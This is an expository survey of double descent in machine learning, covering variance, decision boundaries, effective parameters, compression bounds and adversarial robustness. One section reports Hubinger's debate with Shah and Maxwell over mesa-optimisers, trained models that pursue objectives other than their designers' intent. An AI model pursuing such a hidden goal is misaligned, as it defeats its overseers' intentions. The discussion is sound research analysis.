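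This experiment comes closer to a causal test than the other measurements on real networks, because it changes the variance while keeping width, training time and optimiser fixed, and the error changes too. It still doesn't show what makes the variance large. It also isn't a practical method for engineers, because it uses five independent draws of the noise, which contain much more information than one. The most common of five such labels is wrong for fewer than 3% of images, compared with 15% for a single label. An engineer with one noisy data set can only average over random starts, which removes only part of the variance.

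### Decision boundaries across retrained copies

High variance in a classifier can be seen by plotting its predictions. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took the plane through three training images in the space of all images and coloured each point by the class the network assigned to it. They chose such planes because networks give nearly uniform answers on images of random pixels, so a plane in a random direction shows very little.

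Somepalli et al. (2022) trained ResNet-18s of many widths $k$ on CIFAR-10, with and without 20% label noise, and plotted their decision regions on planes through three training images. With noise, test error had its first minimum at $k=4$ and its peak at $k=10$. At $k=10$ the plane was broken into many small, irregular regions, even around correctly labelled images. At $k=20$ there were fewer of these regions, and at the standard width of $k=64$ the boundaries were smooth.

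The fragmentation score counts the connected regions in a plane through three images, averaged over 1,000 such triplets. It peaked sharply at the threshold. The reproducibility score is the share of points in a plane to which two separately trained networks assign the same class. It was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped at the threshold, so the small regions were in different places in each network. The drop appeared whether the two networks differed in their starting weights or only in their training sample.

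Somepalli and colleagues measured how far each image lies from the edge of its decision region in random directions. As networks widened beyond $k=10$, this distance grew, including for mislabelled images. A network that fits a wrong label also gives wrong answers in a patch around that image, so these patches grew while test error fell. The researchers conclude that most of the extra error at the threshold comes from oscillations that are not needed to fit the data.

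With clean labels, fragmentation still peaked slightly near $k=7$ and reproducibility still dipped, but test error had no peak. Fragmentation is best understood as a visible sign of variance, and a small amount of it is not enough to reverse the fall in test error.

*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) reports that the boundaries of a well-trained network are nearly linear. The two results are compatible because that paper examines boundaries in the space of the network's internal features, where a linear last layer always produces flat ones. It also reports a less obvious finding, that a straight line separates any two classes even after those features are projected onto two dimensions. Göring and colleagues trace the peak to the last layer, which suggests that much of the instability arises there.

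### Sensitivity and curvature

A fragmented function's output changes over short distances, so a network at the threshold should be highly sensitive to small changes in its input. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) measured this sensitivity in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. For each training image, they calculated the largest factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change in the input, then took the root mean square over the images. They trained without weight decay, batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs) or a changing learning rate, to limit explanations other than width for any trend.

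This factor rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. The threshold was at a base width of 14 for convolutional networks and 5 for ResNets trained with 20% label noise. The pattern was the same on test images and on random noise. Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and translation models also showed the same pattern.

The paper also links sensitivity to the weights. Take one layer that multiplies its input $z$ by weights $\theta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product $\theta z$. The gradient with respect to the weights has size $\|g\|\|z\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $\theta^\top g$, whose size is at most $\|\theta\|\|g\|$. Therefore

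$$\|\nabla_z f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\theta\|}{\|z\|}\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|.$$

If the output changes little when the first-layer weights change, it cannot change much when the image changes, unless those weights are large. Another theorem uses the curvature of the training loss to bound how sensitive the loss is to the input. This curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution, and it also peaked at the threshold.

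Training time may explain why sensitivity was higher near the threshold. Wide networks reached zero training error in a few epochs, after which their sensitivity almost stopped growing. Networks near the threshold needed most of the run to fit the data, and their sensitivity kept growing throughout. The distance between the starting and final weights also peaked at the threshold in almost all layers, including for CIFAR-100 with clean labels. He et al. varied capacity by pruning a network and saw no distinct peak in that distance on CIFAR-100, so the peak depends on how capacity is changed.

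Gamba and colleagues call these quantities correlates, and an earlier experiment by the same group supports that cautious wording. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with every label corrupted. The loss around the training images was again sharpest near the threshold and smoother in wider networks, but accuracy on new images stayed close to chance at every width. Width makes the fitted function smoother whether or not the labels have a pattern to learn, so smoothness alone can't produce the second descent.

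A second experiment shows when smoothness helps. The researchers corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and left the other classes unchanged. Test error followed the double-descent curve for images from the 80 untouched classes but not for images from the 20 corrupted ones. A smooth function spreads each training label over its neighbourhood, which helps if most nearby labels are right and hurts if most are wrong. This is less reassuring than benign overfitting in linear regression, where the noise ends up in directions that hardly affect predictions. Wide networks in these experiments confidently gave the wrong answer across a large region around each mislabelled image, but their average error fell because they did better everywhere else.

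Curvature also underlies effective dimensionality, an older statistical measure that Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied to double descent. The curvature of the training loss in different directions in the space of weights is given by the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its matrix of second derivatives. For a constant $z>0$,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

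A direction with curvature far above $z$ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a flat direction adds almost 0. With $z=1$, curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give $0.99+0.91+0.50+0.01=2.41$. The sum is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. In a small network with 2,181 weights, Maddox and colleagues moved the solution a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions, and every point kept its label. Moving it 0.1 along the three most curved directions visibly shifted the decision boundary.

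They then trained ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100. Among networks with almost no training loss, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width grew. Effective dimensionality is computed from training data alone, so it could help choose among networks that all fit their data. It also tracked test loss when they varied depth, while few of the other measurements here were tested across depths.

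The measure has limits:

- It says little about networks that have not fitted their data. A tiny network has few determined directions and predicts badly.
- Rescaling the weights of two neighbouring layers can change the curvature without changing the function at all, so comparisons only make sense between networks with the same parameterisation.
- The researchers calculated only 100 eigenvalues for the ResNets, so the estimate can never exceed 100.

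They present effective dimensionality as an explanation of double descent, arguing that flat solutions take up more of the space in a larger network and that gradient descent finds them more easily. Their experiments support the correlation, but they did not test the explanation by changing the effective dimensionality while holding the width fixed.

Their CIFAR-100 runs only partly reproduced an earlier result. With clean labels, the ResNets' test loss peaked but their test error did not, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had reported a peak in test error for the same kind of network on the same data. Test loss can rise while the number of mistakes stays the same, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. With 20% label noise, test error peaked too.

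### The comparison with jamming

In 2018 and 2019, physicists Spigler, Geiger and colleagues compared the interpolation threshold to jamming, the point at which loosely packed grains lock into a rigid solid. The grains can rearrange to avoid overlapping only up to a critical density.

In the comparison, each training example is a constraint, and the parameters provide the freedom to rearrange. The hinge loss is zero for an example that the network classifies correctly by a set margin and otherwise grows with the shortfall, much as the energy of two soft grains is zero until they touch. Nakkiran and colleagues recount that fully connected networks trained on MNIST with this loss went through such a transition once they had enough parameters to bring the training loss near zero.

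The jamming analogy explains why the threshold can be sharp and why it resembles a counting rule. Frictionless spheres jam when the number of contacts matches the number of ways they can move, just as least squares reaches its threshold when the number of equations matches the number of unknowns. The analogy does not by itself explain the peak in test error, because jamming concerns whether a solution exists, while test error concerns how that solution behaves between the training examples. Explaining the peak also requires the variance measurements, which show that a barely possible solution is highly sensitive to noise.

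*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) treats double descent as a phase transition between two regimes of learning. It argues that the same curve appears in so many different models that it needs a general explanation.

### A toy model that stores its data points

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues built a model small enough to see directly what it had stored, which the measurements above do not show. Their group at the AI company Anthropic had already studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

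Each input is a list of 10,000 features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so an input has about ten active features. The researchers scaled every input to length 1. The model squeezes the input $x$ into $m$ hidden units, often just two, and tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained it to minimise squared error on $T$ inputs and varied $T$.

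With few training examples, the hidden vectors $h$ of the $T$ examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, so the model had stored its data. Storing examples this way works because two sparse inputs rarely share an active feature. When the hidden vector points to one corner, the features of neighbouring examples get a weaker signal, and a negative offset $b$ pushes that signal below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

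With many training inputs, the data points no longer formed a polygon of their own. Instead, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. Those five features are useful on any input, including new ones.

To follow the change, the researchers gave each example a dimensionality,

$$D_i=\frac{\|h_i\|^4}{\sum_j(h_i\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

$D_i$ measures how much of the hidden space is devoted to example $i$. For a regular polygon in two dimensions, the sum in the denominator equals $T\|h_i\|^4/2$, so $D_i=2/T$, and models trained on small data sets matched this. The same quantity for features was close to zero in small data sets and jumped for five features in large ones. In between, neither pattern held, and the test loss had a clear bump. The switch from data points to features occurred as the training set grew, so this is sample-wise double descent,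 not a change during a single training run. When the number of hidden units was also varied, larger models did worse in some regions.

The data contained no label noise. Two units cannot represent all 10,000 features, so the model always misses some of the signal. The missed signal has the same effect as noise does in the linear calculations. Weaker weight decay made the double descent stronger, as in other models.

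Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their comments appear alongside it. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but general features appeared at about 20,000 inputs instead of 5,000. In the middle regime, Jermyn's test loss reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, because every input has length 1, so the original model did slightly worse than that baseline and Jermyn's did far worse. Neither side found the reason for the discrepancy. *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* describes Marius Hobbhahn's replication, which used a tenth as many features and less sparse inputs, and also tried other loss functions and an extra non-linearity. Double descent appeared in those versions too.

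Jermyn then tested what determines when the switch happens. Stronger weight decay did not bring it forward, as it should have if the model stops storing examples because weight decay keeps its weights too small. The timing depended on how often features occur, as expected if the model needs several examples of each feature in combination with different features. In models with two hidden units and very different sparsities, general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set. At a frequency of 0.001, that means about 10,000 inputs, which lies between the two groups' figures. With more hidden units, the curves lined up less cleanly.

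Jermyn also repeated a single input five times in a set of 30,000. The model gave that input its own corner next to four general features, and the fifth feature disappeared. Storing the repeated input therefore took space from a feature that was useful on new data.

The evidence for this toy model is causal. The researchers could see what the model stored, and when they changed how often features appeared, the switch from storing examples to storing features moved by the predicted amount. Henighan and colleagues call their account naive and leave open whether it holds for real models. Checking that would require distinguishing stored examples from general features in a network whose features nobody chose in advance.

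## Is parameter count the right measure of capacity?

Most of the curves so far plot test error against the number of parameters, features or units. That number is a sensible measure of capacity only if each added parameter contributes to capacity in the same way as the last, which was not the case in several of the experiments that made double descent famous.

### Trees and boosting

A decision tree sorts examples into leaves through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some value. It predicts the average label of the training examples in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree on 10,000 MNIST images and counted its leaves as parameters. Once every leaf contained only one class, the tree could not grow further. To add more parameters, they averaged several fully grown trees, which differed because each split considered a random choice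 of features, and counted the leaves of all of them. Test error began its second descent exactly where they switched from enlarging one tree to adding more.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves made the error either follow a U or fall and level off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. The double-descent curve appeared when they joined the two curves, increasing leaves first and then trees. The peak moved when they made the switch at 50, 100 or 200 leaves, and an early enough switch removed it.

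Belkin's boosting experiment has the same structure. Boosting trains small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Belkin and colleagues added rounds until the training error was about zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. Curth and colleagues again found that test error followed a U or levelled off as rounds were added, and fell steadily as more models were averaged.

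Others had already objected to the tree experiment. In December 2019, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that the learning algorithm changes at the threshold, and that it is unsurprising that averaging reduces error. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) attributes the fall in error to the law of large numbers, because more trees make the average more stable without making the fitted function more complex.

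Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, based their objection on learning theory. The standard bound on the error of a weighted average of classifiers contains the weighted average of their complexities, so a forest of a thousand trees counts as no more complex than its average tree. They therefore measured a forest's complexity by the average size of its trees. Plotted against that measure, Belkin's second descent is a vertical drop at a single point, because the trees stay the same size while their number grows.

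Forests of 256 trees were trained on five data sets, with each tree allowed between 2 and 16,384 leaves. Single trees overfitted in the classical way on four of the five. As the leaf limit increased, the forests' error kept falling on four data sets, but on the fifth it rose slightly at the highest limits.

Buschjäger and Morik's own complexity measure did not predict which method would do better, though. On four data sets, forests had a higher average complexity than single trees, because random sampling leads to poorer splits and so to larger trees, yet the forests overfitted less. A forest trained to imitate an overfitted tree still showed no U-shaped test error curve. A single tree trained to imitate a good forest overfitted despite its lower complexity. Buschjäger and Morik conclude that the training algorithm matters more than any measure of size.

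### Two ways of adding features in regression

In Belkin's main experiment, least squares on random Fourier features, there seems to be only one way to add parameters, which is to add features. Curth and colleagues found two. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm fit to labels $\mathbf y$ is

$$\hat\beta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i^\top\mathbf y}{s_i}\,v_i,$$

with the singular values $s_i$ and directions $u_i$, $v_i$ defined earlier. The labels determine $n$ numbers, one for each direction $v_i$, however many features there are. The same predictions come from a two-step procedure that first finds the $n$ directions from the inputs alone, without the labels, and then runs ordinary least squares on them. Below the threshold, a new feature adds a fitted direction. Above it, a new feature only changes which $n$ directions the first step finds.

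To separate the two effects, Curth and colleagues used principal component regression, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. They varied the number of directions kept independently of the number of features. The table lists the two axes for all three experiments.

| Method | First way of adding parameters | Second way | Where Belkin's curve switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Leaves in one tree | More trees | Every leaf holds one class |
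| Boosting | More rounds | More boosted models | Training error near zero |
| Regression | Fitted directions | Features beyond that number | Features equal examples |

In regression too, the error followed a U as the number of directions grew and fell with extra features. Fixing the number of directions at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 before adding extra features moved the peak or removed it. Alternating between the two kinds of increase could produce any number of peaks. A second descent also occurred in models with too few directions to fit the 10,000 training images exactly, so it does not depend on interpolation.

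This shows that the peak need not sit at the interpolation threshold for every estimator, but the argument is weaker for regression than for trees. With trees, Belkin and colleagues chose to stop growing one tree and start averaging several. In regression, one fixed rule, gradient descent from zero, produces both halves of the curve, so an analyst who keeps adding features will still see test error peak at $p=n$.

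### Effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also propose a replacement for the horizontal axis. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i \hat s^i(x)\,y_i$, and statisticians call such methods smoothers. For any set of $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\hat s}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\hat s(x_j)\|^2 .$$

Nearest-neighbour averaging predicts by averaging the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples. Each label gets a weight of $1/k$, so the squared weights sum to $1/k$, and multiplying by the number of training examples $n$ gives $n/k$ effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest 100 uses 100.

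For ordinary least squares, the count on the training inputs equals the number of features up to the threshold. Past the threshold, the model predicts each training label exactly, so the count stays at $n$. Curth and colleagues proposed calculating the count on new inputs instead. The formulas from the section on linear models give both counts for the weak-feature example with 40 training examples.

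| Features used | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.70 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.40 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.53 |
| 80 | 40 | 41 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.63 |

When error is plotted against the count on new inputs, the models past the threshold run back to the left instead of lying to the right of the peak. As they gain features, their count falls from 1,600 to 27 and their error falls too. The model with 80 features has almost the same count as the one with 20, but half the error. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in their versions of Belkin's tree, boosting and regression experiments, where the points that had formed the second descent moved back onto lower and flatter U-shaped curves.

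Plotting test error against the effective count is somewhat circular. If the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights don't depend on the labels, the noise gives the prediction at $x$ a variance of $\sigma^2\|\hat s(x)\|^2$. The effective count on new inputs is therefore the average of this variance, rescaled. In the table, dividing 84 by the 40 examples gives 2.1, the factor by which the fit with 60 features amplifies noise. This variance is part of the test error, so a model with a very high count must have a high error, and a peak in the middle of the plot is nearly impossible. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) similarly objects that double descent disappears under such measures by construction. Using a measure based on the similarity of features, it finds that double descent does occur in linear regression, random Fourier features and random forests.

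The measure could still help an analyst choose among models that all have zero training error, because it can be calculated without labels for the new inputs. Curth and colleagues tried this with boosting and call their evidence anecdotal.

Statisticians may not have seen a second descent because they traditionally judged a model by its error on the training inputs with newly drawn labels. An interpolating model returns the training label at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$ at every size past the interpolation threshold. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) makes this argument and shows in a linear regression experiment that double descent appears only in the error on new inputs.

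### Does the argument extend to neural networks?

The 2023 experiments left out neural networks, the models of most practical interest. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) found a way to treat a trained network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels. A single training step changes the weights only slightly, so the change in the output is close to linear in the change of weights. With squared loss, the change of weights is itself linear in the labels. Adding up all the steps therefore approximates the prediction as a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term from the random starting weights. For a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images with small steps, this sum approximated the network's output orders of magnitude more accurately than a single linear approximation made at the start of training.

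They then trained networks with one hidden layer, at many widths, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The test error showed double descent. The effective parameter count on training images rose steadily with width, while the count on new images fell after the width passed the interpolation threshold.

This agrees with the retraining experiments, in which variance falls in wide networks. It does not show that a width sweep combines two axes, as Belkin's tree experiment did, and Curth and colleagues had left open whether networks have two such axes. The weights in the sum also depend on the labels, because the network's gradients change as it learns, so the count is only a proxy for noise variance. The method needs a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably impractical for very large networks.

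One of Belkin's network experiments reused weights from smaller networks, but only below the threshold. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* finds that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly at this switch and may well be an artefact of it. Shah had raised the same suspicion in 2019. Shah read the squared test loss at the threshold as about 0.55 with reused weights and 0.35 without, and thought the small peak that remained could be noise. Weight reuse probably explains much of the peak's height. But the 2026 study did find double descent in the number of hidden units on CIFAR data, and the deep-network sweeps of Nakkiran and colleagues did not depend on such a switch.

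### Flexible models with a preference for simplicity

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to deep learning. The early papers and the linear examples support both claims. Wilson also offers a general reason why large models work, which he calls a soft inductive bias. A designer can allow every function and prevent overfitting by making training favor the simple ones, whereas a small model prevents it by ruling out complicated functions.

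The main illustration is a degree-15 polynomial trained with a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$ on each coefficient $w_j$, where $\gamma>1$. The penalty is heavier for higher powers of $x$, so the fit uses them only if they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems of differing complexity, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every training set size. With the same kind of penalty, a degree-150 polynomial gave sensible curves for structured data and could also fit pure noise exactly.

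A large model does well if its built-in preferences suit the problem, as the weak-feature model also shows. A standard textbook finds that a polynomial of intermediate degree is best, and Wilson attributes this to the textbook's use of the same penalty for every coefficient. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes similar work by Polson and Sokolov, in which the assumptions made before seeing the data determine whether double descent appears.

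Wilson supports the argument with an old theorem. Before seeing any data, give every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the true error rate, $\hat R$ the training error and $n$ the number of examples. The proof is short. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ to $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this chance equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root. The chances for all the models then add up to at most $\delta$.

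The bound depends on the weight of the chosen model and not on the size of the collection of models, so a huge collection does not loosen it if training picks a model with a high weight. Wilson gives high weights to models with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln\frac1{P(h)}$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$, so we can calculate a guarantee from the training error and the file size.

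The five-layer network with 1,558,026 parameters takes up about 50 million bits at ordinary precision. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta=0.05$, the square root comes to 18.6, which is useless as a bound because the error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the square root down to 0.1 would require shrinking the file to about 1,400 bits. Refinements of the idea do give useful results, and Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

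In the second descent, training error is already near zero, so the bound can improve only if larger networks compress to smaller files. Wilson reports that they often do. The proposed reason, which Maddox and colleagues also invoked, is that flat solutions make up a growing share of all solutions as networks get larger. Weights in flat solutions tolerate small changes, so they need fewer bits. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. These results suggest that the preference for simple functions comes largely from the network's design rather than from gradient descent. Wilson still considers it an open question why larger models compress better.

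The bound is weakest on noisy labels, where the peak in test error is clearest. Random wrong labels have no pattern, so a network that memorises them can't be compressed below the information they contain. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, that is about 1.36 bits per image, or 68,000 bits in all. The bound on the error, measured against equally noisy test labels, is then at least 69%. The bound therefore doesn't explain why wide networks predict well after memorising so many wrong labels.

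Wilson also uses effective dimensionality, the count of well-determined directions that Maddox and colleagues applied to double descent. Wilson's plot shows it falling past the threshold in a linear model, but Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall there. The algebra supports their objection, because adding a feature can never reduce a singular value of the data matrix. If the constant in the formula is fixed and the features keep their original scale, effective dimensionality can only grow or stay the same.

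### An edge case?

Two of the three researchers behind the re-analysis later questioned whether double descent deserves so much attention. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) class it as an edge case, a surprising effect that researchers can produce in the laboratory but engineers rarely encounter. They cite the effect of regularisation and note that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally don't show a peak.

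They object mainly to explanations that fit one phenomenon and predict nothing else. As a parody, they rounded the parameters of trained networks and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking without using the test labels, but that is not a reason to regularise the number of primes.

The parody applies to much of the research on correlates of double descent, and partly to their own effective-parameter count, which also follows the test error without using test labels. The count is better justified because it measures something that contributes to error, and for linear smoothers this connection is exact.

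Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want researchers to abandon double descent. They credit work on it with useful by-products, such as Heckel and Yilmaz's use of separate step sizes for different layers, and with leading researchers to re-examine the bias-variance trade-off. They expect the objection that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful, and answer that a noisy estimate of usefulness is better than a random one.

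The strongest argument that the peak matters in practice is that engineers don't always tune. Keeping weight decay or the learning rate fixed across model sizes can make test error rise, and on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, a peak remained even with ideal early stopping. Klishin and colleagues found that in sensor placement, the usual number of measurements is the worst one. Anyone who works with small, noisy data sets and a standard recipe can encounter the peak without looking for it.

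### Do larger models settle on simpler functions?

Evan Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) builds on Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that gradient descent has many possible fits only past the threshold, so its biases determine the result there. In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger inferred that if those biases roughly favor simplicity, then among models with zero training error the larger ones are simpler. Hubinger meant that their "essential complexity" is lower, not that their weights have a shorter description, since weights contain a lot of noise.

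Hubinger was concerned about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one their designers intended. Hubinger thought a search procedure is a compact way to produce good behaviour, so training that favours simplicity may favour such models. Some people expected the problem to fade with more data, because in Bayesian statistics enough data overwhelm any prior preference. Hubinger replied that all the improvement past the threshold comes from training's preferences, so they will still matter as models grow.

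Shah accepted that double descent was real but doubted that it occurs in most realistic settings. Shah thought that if double descent implies that larger models are simpler, that is a reason to suspect something odd about double descent. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be severely under-parameterised because they would have so much data, and noted that the largest GPT-2 model of the time still underfitted its data. What happens past the interpolation threshold would then hardly matter for such systems. Wilson, who is sympathetic to the idea that large models are simple, agrees that many language models are not over-parameterised. Shah added that the case for mesa-optimisers need not depend on double descent, since humans are under-parameterised in the same sense and still pursue goals.

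Shah also asked why a preference for simple functions should take effect only past the threshold, since regularisation acts throughout training. Shah tentatively answered that a model can move towards a simpler solution only along directions in which the training error does not rise, and that such directions appear once there are more parameters than examples. This matches the algebra of the linear case. Shah thought the answer explained the effects of model size and data, but not of training time.

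One commenter pointed out that early stopping removes the peak. Hubinger agreed, but thought the wider lesson about why bigger models do better would still hold. Another commenter, John Maxwell, questioned the word "simple", which can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. A random walk is smooth but has a long description, while a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimisers requires gradient descent to favour functions with short descriptions, and Maxwell saw no proof that it does.

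Later work has found evidence for both meanings. Gamba and colleagues found that wider networks learn smoother functions, though this also held when every label was random, and Wilson cites evidence that larger trained networks compress better. Hubinger's premise is therefore more plausible now than it was in 2019, at least for networks that interpolate their data. The step from that premise to mesa-optimisers remains unsupported, because a compressible function need not contain a search procedure and, as Maxwell argued, two kinds of function can both be compressible without overlapping.

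## Experiments on capacity and adversarial robustness

Average sensitivity to small changes in an image is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because a network can classify the image correctly after almost every small change and still fail after one particular change that an adversary could find. Wide networks are less sensitive on average than networks near the interpolation threshold, but that doesn't necessarily make them harder to fool, so several groups have measured robust error directly in networks of many sizes.

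### Measuring robust error

Most of these experiments let the adversary change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 ($\varepsilon=8/255$). Others limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Researchers can only estimate robust error by attacking the network, so the figure depends on the attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports a robust error of 44.1% for one network with a published attack and 45.0% with its own version of that attack. Many later papers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that their figures are comparable.

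Weak attacks are a particular problem when comparing networks of different sizes. If an attack happens to fail more often on large networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that this explained why some earlier studies found that extra parameters help against attacks and others found that they hurt.

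They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and on unaltered images. They then attacked 1,000 test images under a range of perturbation limits and repeated the test with AutoAttack. A tool that detects known ways in which attacks fail found no failures. In all three cases, wider networks made fewer mistakes under attack, even at sizes where extra width no longer reduced error on unaltered images.

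This is good evidence that width helps ordinary networks somewhat, but it only compares them with each other. A wide network can be more robust than a narrow one and still be vulnerable to attack. Gupta and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the best validation accuracy from each run, which works like early stopping and could have hidden a double descent peak.

### Adversarial training

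Adversarial training, the usual defence, solves

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $x_i$, whose label is $y_i$. The inner maximum is the largest loss an adversary could cause on that image. The outer minimum is the smallest sum of these losses that any choice of weights can give. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network to get altered images and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them. Because of the attacks, each training step takes roughly nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

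Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues (2017), whose CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44% (a robust error of 56%). According to Gupta and colleagues, Madry and colleagues also found that wider networks tended to be more robust.

Adversarial training should need more capacity than ordinary training, because the classifier has to give the right label throughout a small box around each training image rather than only at the image itself. Within this box, each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image can vary. Some boundaries that separate the images cut through these boxes, so the network needs a more complex boundary. The interpolation threshold should therefore lie at a larger width, as it does with data augmentation.

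To look for a peak at this new threshold, Nakkiran and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18s of many widths on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with no label noise. They limited each adversarial change to a Euclidean length of 0.5 in one set of runs and 1.0 in another, and trained each network for 800 epochs. Robust test error had a prominent peak as width grew, whereas the test error of ResNet18s trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 had only plateaued.

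That contrast suggests that adversarial training creates a peak by itself, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The adversarial runs used half as many images and trained with SGD at a learning rate starting at 0.1, instead of Adam with a small fixed rate. Nakkiran and colleagues did not report ordinary training under the same settings, which would have shown whether adversarial training was responsible for the peak.

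### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that robust test error can rise late in adversarial training, whereas test error in ordinary training on clean labels usually keeps falling or levels off. They trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with several times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this pattern robust overfitting.

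The same thing happened on every data set tested. In the table, the perturbation limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other data sets.

| Data | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
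| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The "best epoch" is the one with the lowest robust error. On the three smaller data sets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose substantially, so monitoring clean error alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its final robust error varied by about nine points between epochs.

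They tried smoother learning rate schedules to test whether the sudden cut in learning rate caused robust error to rise. With these schedules, robust error rose more smoothly but still rose, and its lowest value during training was higher than with the sudden cut.

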